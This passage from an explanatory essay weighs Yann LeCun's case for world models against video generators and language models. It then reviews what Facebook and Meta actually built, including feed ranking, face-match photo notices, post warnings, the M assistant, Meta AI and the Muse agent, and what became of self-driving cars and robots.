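Video generators still have to produce every visible detail. Many use diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise added to real video until it can turn pure noise into a clip. Different noise produces different clips, so the ball can roll left in one and right in another, and neither needs to be blurred. The blur example is no longer a good argument against generating video, even though nobody can write down the full distribution of possible frames.

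LeCun also objects that generating realistic video isn't the same as understanding how the world works. He told Manyika that training on pixels "doesn't work that well" because so many details can't be predicted from the input.

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on the other side. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, gave the company's video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction for each of 62 kinds of task that it hadn't been trained to do. It could find the edges of objects, show objects floating or sinking, and move a circle through a maze. Given ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of them at least once, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo sees them, so it could have contributed to these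 results, but the researchers found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture.

Measurements of the videos themselves support LeCun. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks with measurable answers. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, and two pendulums of equal length should swing in time even if one is heavier. The highest score was 57.76 out of 100. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open generators on chain reactions of colliding objects. On a scale of 0 to 1, the overlap between generated and correct motion averaged 0.194 when only location counted and 0.043 when timing counted too. Neither study included Veo, so the best generators may do better.

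A generator that makes bad videos may still have learned something about physics. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran real clips backwards through three generators and trained simple classifiers on the activity inside. For the best generator, the classifiers told possible events from impossible ones 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2. Classifiers trained on the compressed video that enters the generators scored only 50%, so the improvement must come from the generators' own processing. This is evidence against the idea that a network learns little about dynamics from generating detail. It doesn't show that the generators can use what they learned to act, and *From Generation to Simulation* cites a study which found that prediction, not reconstruction, makes a video network's encodings relevant to action. Roboticists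 are trying both approaches. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a robot controller on a JEPA encoder and describes several others that adapt video generators.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, as Dina reports. He then co-founded AMI (advanced machine intelligence) Labs to build world models. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Others share his interest in world models, which ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) calls the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limits in language models.

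LeCun grants that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but in July he called them "completely useless, essentially" for "real signals" such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He told Manyika that a pure language model also can't plan, because it has no world model in which to try out actions and search for the best one. He expects such models to fail on unusual questions because people can't write training answers for every possible question.

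The mathematical results of 2026 are a serious problem for the last two arguments. OpenAI's models, which start by learning to predict text, have produced groundbreaking results, and finding a long new proof seems to require planning or something equally good. The answer to an open problem also can't have been in the training set. LeCun replies that systems that generate many candidates and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", and that programs and proofs are unusual because a computer can check them. That is fair, but it makes his claim much narrower. If a language model can get this far with search and automatic checking, "dead end" is a poor description of it.

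He is on firmer ground with the physical world. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos correctly, but only 64.6% of those about the physics. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished less than two points behind V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, so the JEPA route had no real lead in the area where LeCun thinks language models are weakest. (Both models date from 2025.)

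In his best-known argument, LeCun says that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He points out in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in as much data through vision as the largest language model has from text. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on a collection with over 60 times that many hours of video, and it still did little better than chance on IntPhys 2, so the amount of visual data can't be what gives the child the advantage. LeCun could answer that a child also touches things, moves around and sees one continuous world instead of millions of short clips. That may well be right, but it is a different argument from the one about the amount of data.

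### What would settle the dispute

IntPhys 2 could be a fair test of JEPAs against language models, because Bordes and colleagues have kept the answers for 344 of its videos private. People score 92.4% on those videos. If a JEPA trained without any text reached 90% while the latest language models stayed near 55%, LeCun would have good evidence that text is the wrong place to start. If a language model reached 90% first, he would be wrong about how little such models can do with real signals.

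The experiment with Cosmos doesn't show whether JEPA or video generators work better, because Cosmos had different training data and tried a tenth as many movements at each step. To find out, researchers would need to train both kinds of network on the same video with the same computing power, then have them control the same robot without pictures of intermediate goals.

LeCun uses driving as a benchmark. Columbia Engineering quotes him as saying that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. The most convincing result he could produce would be a system that learned mostly by watching video and then needed only about 20 hours of driving practice. AMI Labs may be closer to this than outsiders know, since it has kept its progress largely secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

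## What Facebook and others built: feeds, photo warnings and assistants

Facebook could build most of the products LeCun had described without machines that understand physics. Supervised learning was already good enough to rank posts and match faces, and some of these systems were running when he made his forecasts. Griffin reported in *Facebook planning robots to stop you uploading drunken photos* (2014) that the lab's work was already helping to pick the links each user was most likely to click.

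### How the feed chooses posts

LeCun expected AI to understand content and people well enough to sort the flood of information reaching Facebook's users. Facebook wrote in November 2015 that the data it had to consider when filling a news feed was growing by about 50% a year.

LeCun explained the basic method in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*. Facebook describes every post, photo, comment and user with a list of numbers, and compares the lists to estimate whether a person will be interested in something. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for cycling and one for baking. A keen cyclist is (0.9, 0.1), a video of a bike race is (0.8, 0.3) and a cake recipe is (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score for each post:

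- Bike race: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- Cake recipe: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The bike race ranks first. Real lists are much longer, and training sets the numbers in them, so a single number rarely represents a topic as clear as cycling. The network learns from what people clicked on, watched or skipped. Clicks serve as labels, although people don't click for that purpose.

A large network would be too slow to score every available item, so these systems first use a fast program to retrieve promising candidates, then a larger network to rank them. PPC Land reports that Andromeda, Meta's system for retrieving ads and doing the early ranking, raised the quality of ads on Facebook by 14% in one quarter of 2025.

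Meta now also uses language models to analyze posts and choose ads. According to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), one model processes every public post in Instagram's feed and in Reels, its short-video service, and records features such as topic and tone. Meta has also begun using language models to consider an ad and a person's preferences together, instead of scoring every possible ad separately. The company gave more figures in an October call, which Eastmoney published in abridged Chinese translation as *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). In the table, a conversion is an action the advertiser wanted, such as a purchase.

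| Change | Effect Meta reported | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better models of users and of ad ranking, Facebook | Ad clicks up 8.3%, conversions up 15.7% | Second |
| Early pilots of language models that infer preferences for ads, Instagram | Conversions in apps up 1% | Second |
| New ranking network for Reels, Instagram | Visits up 0.15% | Second |
| More relevant Reels, Instagram | Viewing time up more than 4% | Third |
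| New retrieval method borrowed from language models, Facebook | Reels viewing time up 1% | Third |

Only Meta can run these tests, and it chooses which results to report to investors. The figures are still believable, partly because many are so small. The 0.15% came from what Meta called its largest single improvement to Reels ranking. Small gains add up, and time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10% over the year, largely because of better recommendations. Meta (2025) had credited its recommendation systems with 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads, its text-based network.

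### Predicting clicks is not the same as knowing what people want

The feed can predict very well what people will do and still show them things they would rather not see. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook's ranking formula had, from 2017, counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. A much simplified version would be:

score = P(like) + 5 × P(angry reaction)

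Suppose a political rant has a 5% chance of getting a like from you and a 10% chance of getting an angry face, while a friend's wedding photo has a 30% chance of a like and no chance of an angry face. If a like counts as 1 point and an angry face as 5, the rant scores 0.55 and the photo 0.30, so the rant ranks higher. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020. With that weight, the rant scores 0.05 and the photo ranks higher, although the predictions are the same. A better network would have made the predictions more accurate, but people at Facebook still had to decide how much weight to give an angry face.

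Time spent has a similar weakness, because people can spend an hour on videos and wish afterwards that they hadn't. In August, Meta settled with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, for $18 billion according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The settlement doesn't prove that the feed caused harm, but it is a good reason not to treat rising viewing time as proof that people are getting what they want.

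Meta has recently given users a more direct way to say what they want. Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets them describe it in ordinary words, and Facebook has a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Meta says more than 80% of the people who engage with the tool keep using it, but doesn't say how many people that is. LeCun's forecast has held up well for content, since software can now describe a post's subject and tone. The evidence that software understands people is much weaker, because nearly all of Meta's figures measure clicks, purchases and time spent.

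### Photos that other people upload

The photo notice is the clearest case of Facebook building what LeCun described. Moore wrote in *New Facebook A.I. Tool Could Spell The End Of Drunken Selfies* that LeCun wanted Facebook to tell you at once when a stranger posted your photo without your approval. In December 2017 Facebook introduced roughly that feature, notifying users when someone uploaded a photo of them, even if nobody had tagged them. Users could then tag themselves, leave the photo alone or report it.

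Face matching made this possible. A network turns each face into a template, again a list of numbers, and two templates that are close together probably belong to the same person. LeCun's team told Higginbotham (*How Facebook is teaching computers to see*, 2015) that the software could only judge whether two photos showed the same person, and that naming the person was a separate step. Facebook claimed 98% accuracy and said it could find someone in one picture out of 800 million in under five seconds.

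Accuracy on pairs of photos can be misleading at that scale. A system that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million will still produce about 1,000 false matches if it compares a new face with a billion templates, but it will almost never produce one if it compares the face with 500 of the uploader's friends. Facebook notified people only if they were allowed to see the photo. This protected the uploader's privacy, but it also meant that you would not be notified if a stranger shared your picture with only their own friends. Facebook also did not let you blur your face in a tourist's snapshot of Times Square, an idea that Higginbotham discussed with LeCun.

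A more basic problem with the notice was that Facebook had to keep a template of your face to warn you that someone had posted it. Higginbotham reported in 2015 that the company had already left automatic tagging off in Canada and the European Union because of privacy concerns, and in 2017 it did not offer the new notice in either place. In early 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit over Facebook's collection of face data in Illinois, where companies need consent to collect it. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched face recognition on by that November, when the company announced that it would shut the feature down and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

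The product LeCun forecast was working in 2019 but has since been shut down. The shutdown counts against the idea that people would come to rely on Facebook to protect their pictures, but not against his judgement of the technology, which worked well enough for hundreds of millions of people to leave it on. Meta has since moved in nearly the opposite direction on photos. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company let users apply AI edits to pictures on other people's public Instagram accounts without asking those people for explicit permission.

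### Warnings before you post

Six months after LeCun forecast a warning about embarrassing photos, Higginbotham wrote that Facebook could not yet build it and that LeCun had offered it as a thought experiment. LeCun also corrected press accounts that the software would compare a user's drunk and sober faces. He told her that this "would not be face recognition", because who was in the picture wouldn't matter. The software would learn from other examples what looks embarrassing.

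Embarrassment depends on the audience, which makes it much harder for a program to learn to recognize than a face. Your friends might love a party photo that would get you into trouble at work. Researchers who responded to the forecast in The Conversation were working on a model that weighed the social benefit of sharing something against the privacy risk for each possible audience. For example, it would recommend showing the photo to a friend if the benefit was 3 and the risk was 1, but not to your boss if the benefit was 0 and the risk was 5. These numbers are difficult to find. The researchers pointed out that a program would have to consider when and where someone took the photo, who was in it, how they looked and the user's privacy settings.

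LeCun told Wired, in a remark that Moore quotes, that a machine would have to understand both content and people to do this. He called it "an AI-complete problem", meaning one as hard as building human-level AI.

In July 2019, Instagram introduced a warning for comments. When someone writes a comment that its software classifies as offensive, Instagram asks whether they are sure they want to post it. It added a similar warning for captions that December. These warnings resemble LeCun's assistant, but they protect other people, while his assistant would save users from embarrassing themselves. Detecting offensive comments is also easier, because users report them and so provide plenty of labelled examples, whereas hardly anyone reports their own party photos as regrettable.

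The nudity protection that Instagram announced in April 2024 comes closer. Software on the phone looks for nude pictures in private messages, blurs them for the recipient, and reminds the sender to be careful. The sender can still withdraw the picture. Instagram turns this on by default for users under 18. So Meta now warns people about photos they may regret, but only in private messages and only about nudity, which is fairly easy to recognise. The software doesn't consider whether the sender's boss or mother will see the picture.

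Better image recognition might not have been enough for a general warning. Suppose users regret one photo in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. For every million photos, it would give 900 useful warnings and about 50,000 pointless ones, and most people would soon turn it off. Language models that accept images could probably describe an awkward party photo quite well, but Facebook also has little reason to interrupt people who are posting, because it earns more when they post more.

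Facebook probably shipped automatic hashtag suggestions, which were a much smaller promise. Griffin wrote in December 2014 that Facebook's software was already reading posts and suggesting hashtags, although the BBC had called this the next stage. The lab certainly had a method, because a FAIR paper from that year, *#TagSpace*, trained a network to predict the hashtags people had put on their posts. There is no good evidence that many people used the suggestions.

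### Facebook M and its human staff

Facebook's first real attempt at an assistant was M, which it began testing in its Messenger app in August 2015. M could buy things, have gifts delivered, and book restaurants and travel. Facebook said openly that people did much of the work. The software suggested replies, and human operators judged them and then wrote replies that the software could learn from.

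M included the lab's memory networks, which had answered questions about Frodo. It had learned to ask people who wanted flowers "What's your budget?" and "Where are you sending them?" This was useful, but far short of handling any request a customer might make.

Facebook wanted M to serve billions of people, and said this would be possible only if the software could handle most requests alone. When Facebook closed M in January 2018, Wired reported an insider's estimate that the software had never automated more than 30% of the work. Suppose a billion people each made one request a day and 70% of the requests took an operator two minutes. Facebook would need about 2.9 million operators working eight hours every day. M failed because the technology wasn't ready, and Facebook couldn't ignore the failure because M cost so much to run.

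### Meta AI, Muse and ChatGPT

Assistants became cheap enough for general use once language models could write the replies themselves. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meta followed in September 2023 with Meta AI, built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta AI has run on a newer language model, Muse Spark, since April 2026. Meta said in July that the assistant's daily users had increased by 60% since the change, and Eastmoney reports that the time each person spends with it has doubled since April.

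Meta also has a separate agent, Muse, which carries out tasks instead of just answering questions. It came out in the US on 8 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models so far. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, describes features that help these models remember context, recover from mistakes and keep working on long tasks.

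| Service | Users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's apps together | 3.64 billion a day | Third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's products, mainly ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | September 2026 |
| Meta AI | More than 1 billion a month | October 2025 |
| Muse | More than 10 million accounts, about a quarter of them in use on a given day | October 2026 |

OpenAI gave its figure in "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026), a month after CTV News reported that it had passed one billion. The Meta AI figure, from PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*, is nearly a year older and counts monthly users, while OpenAI's counts weekly users. If a billion people each used an assistant on one random day a month, only about 230 million of them would use it in a given week. Meta AI may therefore have far fewer regular users than ChatGPT, even though Meta can offer it to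 more than three billion people a day. LeCun was right that assistants would become very popular, but the leading one did not come from Facebook, where he expected to build one.

Veiga reports that Muse has 10 million accounts, all in the US and Canada. About 2.5 million people use it each day, which is still tiny by Meta's standards. Part of the reason is cost, as it was with M, though the money now goes to computing power instead of staff. Meta told investors that Muse uses too much computing power for a worldwide launch, and that it plans to make the agent ten times more efficient within a year.

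### Does the assistant stand between you and the network?

In most uses of ChatGPT and Meta AI, a person asks for something and the assistant answers, which is much simpler than the go-between role LeCun had in mind.

Muse is closer to the original idea because it stands between you and part of the digital world, for example by dealing with an airline's website for you. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* describes an agent that sends emails, fills in forms, tries to lower bills, keeps working after you close the app, and makes suggestions without being asked. You choose which accounts it can use, and it needs your approval for sensitive steps such as sending an email or paying, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026).

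Muse mostly handles your dealings with shops rather than with your friends. Shopping is its most common use, and the average order is worth more than $200. Meta's account of Muse doesn't mention it checking your posts for things your mother shouldn't see, or looking for pictures of you that other people upload.

Meta's business model also gives it a reason to make the agent less protective than LeCun suggested. Most people will use Muse for free, and Meta plans to charge merchants a commission on the sales Muse generates. Users can also connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalise their content and ads. OpenAI faces similar pressures with ChatGPT, and says that its advertising pilot was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year within six weeks. Both companies have a conflict of interest if they sell access to users' attention while offering an agent meant to protect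 it. Both sell subscriptions, which would reduce the conflict, but most users don't pay for one.

Privacy was the main objection to the assistant in 2014, when the BBC expected campaigners to demand that it be opt-in. They got much of what they wanted on face recognition, which Facebook made opt-in in 2019 and later shut down. Meta now promotes its assistants as private. WhatsApp has an incognito mode in which Meta says even it can't see what you ask, and Meta has promised something similar for Muse. NDTV collected posts mocking Mark Zuckerberg for talking about privacy. If these protections work, they keep Meta from reading your conversations with the assistant, but they don't help you control what your friends and colleagues learn about you, which was the purpose of the warnings and photo notices.

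### Dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots

LeCun's ten-year forecast covered dialogue systems, self-driving cars and robots. Dialogue systems met the forecast about six months before its May 2024 deadline. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a figure that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated in the keynote recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). LeCun left out feed and ad ranking, which were reaching billions of people by the end of the decade and were probably a bigger application than any of the three.

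Self-driving cars were on the road by the deadline, but they were rare. In May 2024 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That number had reached 250,000 by April 2025. In October 2025, Willison saw more Waymos than ordinary cars on the road outside a San Francisco conference, though one street in the city where Waymo is best known isn't typical of other places.

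Ride counts depend on more than how well the software drives. California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. A city can also have no robotaxis because the cars are expensive or local rules forbid them.

Robots are common in warehouses. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed a million of them, mostly to carry shelves and handle packages in buildings designed for the purpose. The maintenance robots LeCun mentioned would have to work in places not designed for them. In 2025, a robot arm running V-JEPA 2, a model from his own lab, was still unreliable even at moving a box.
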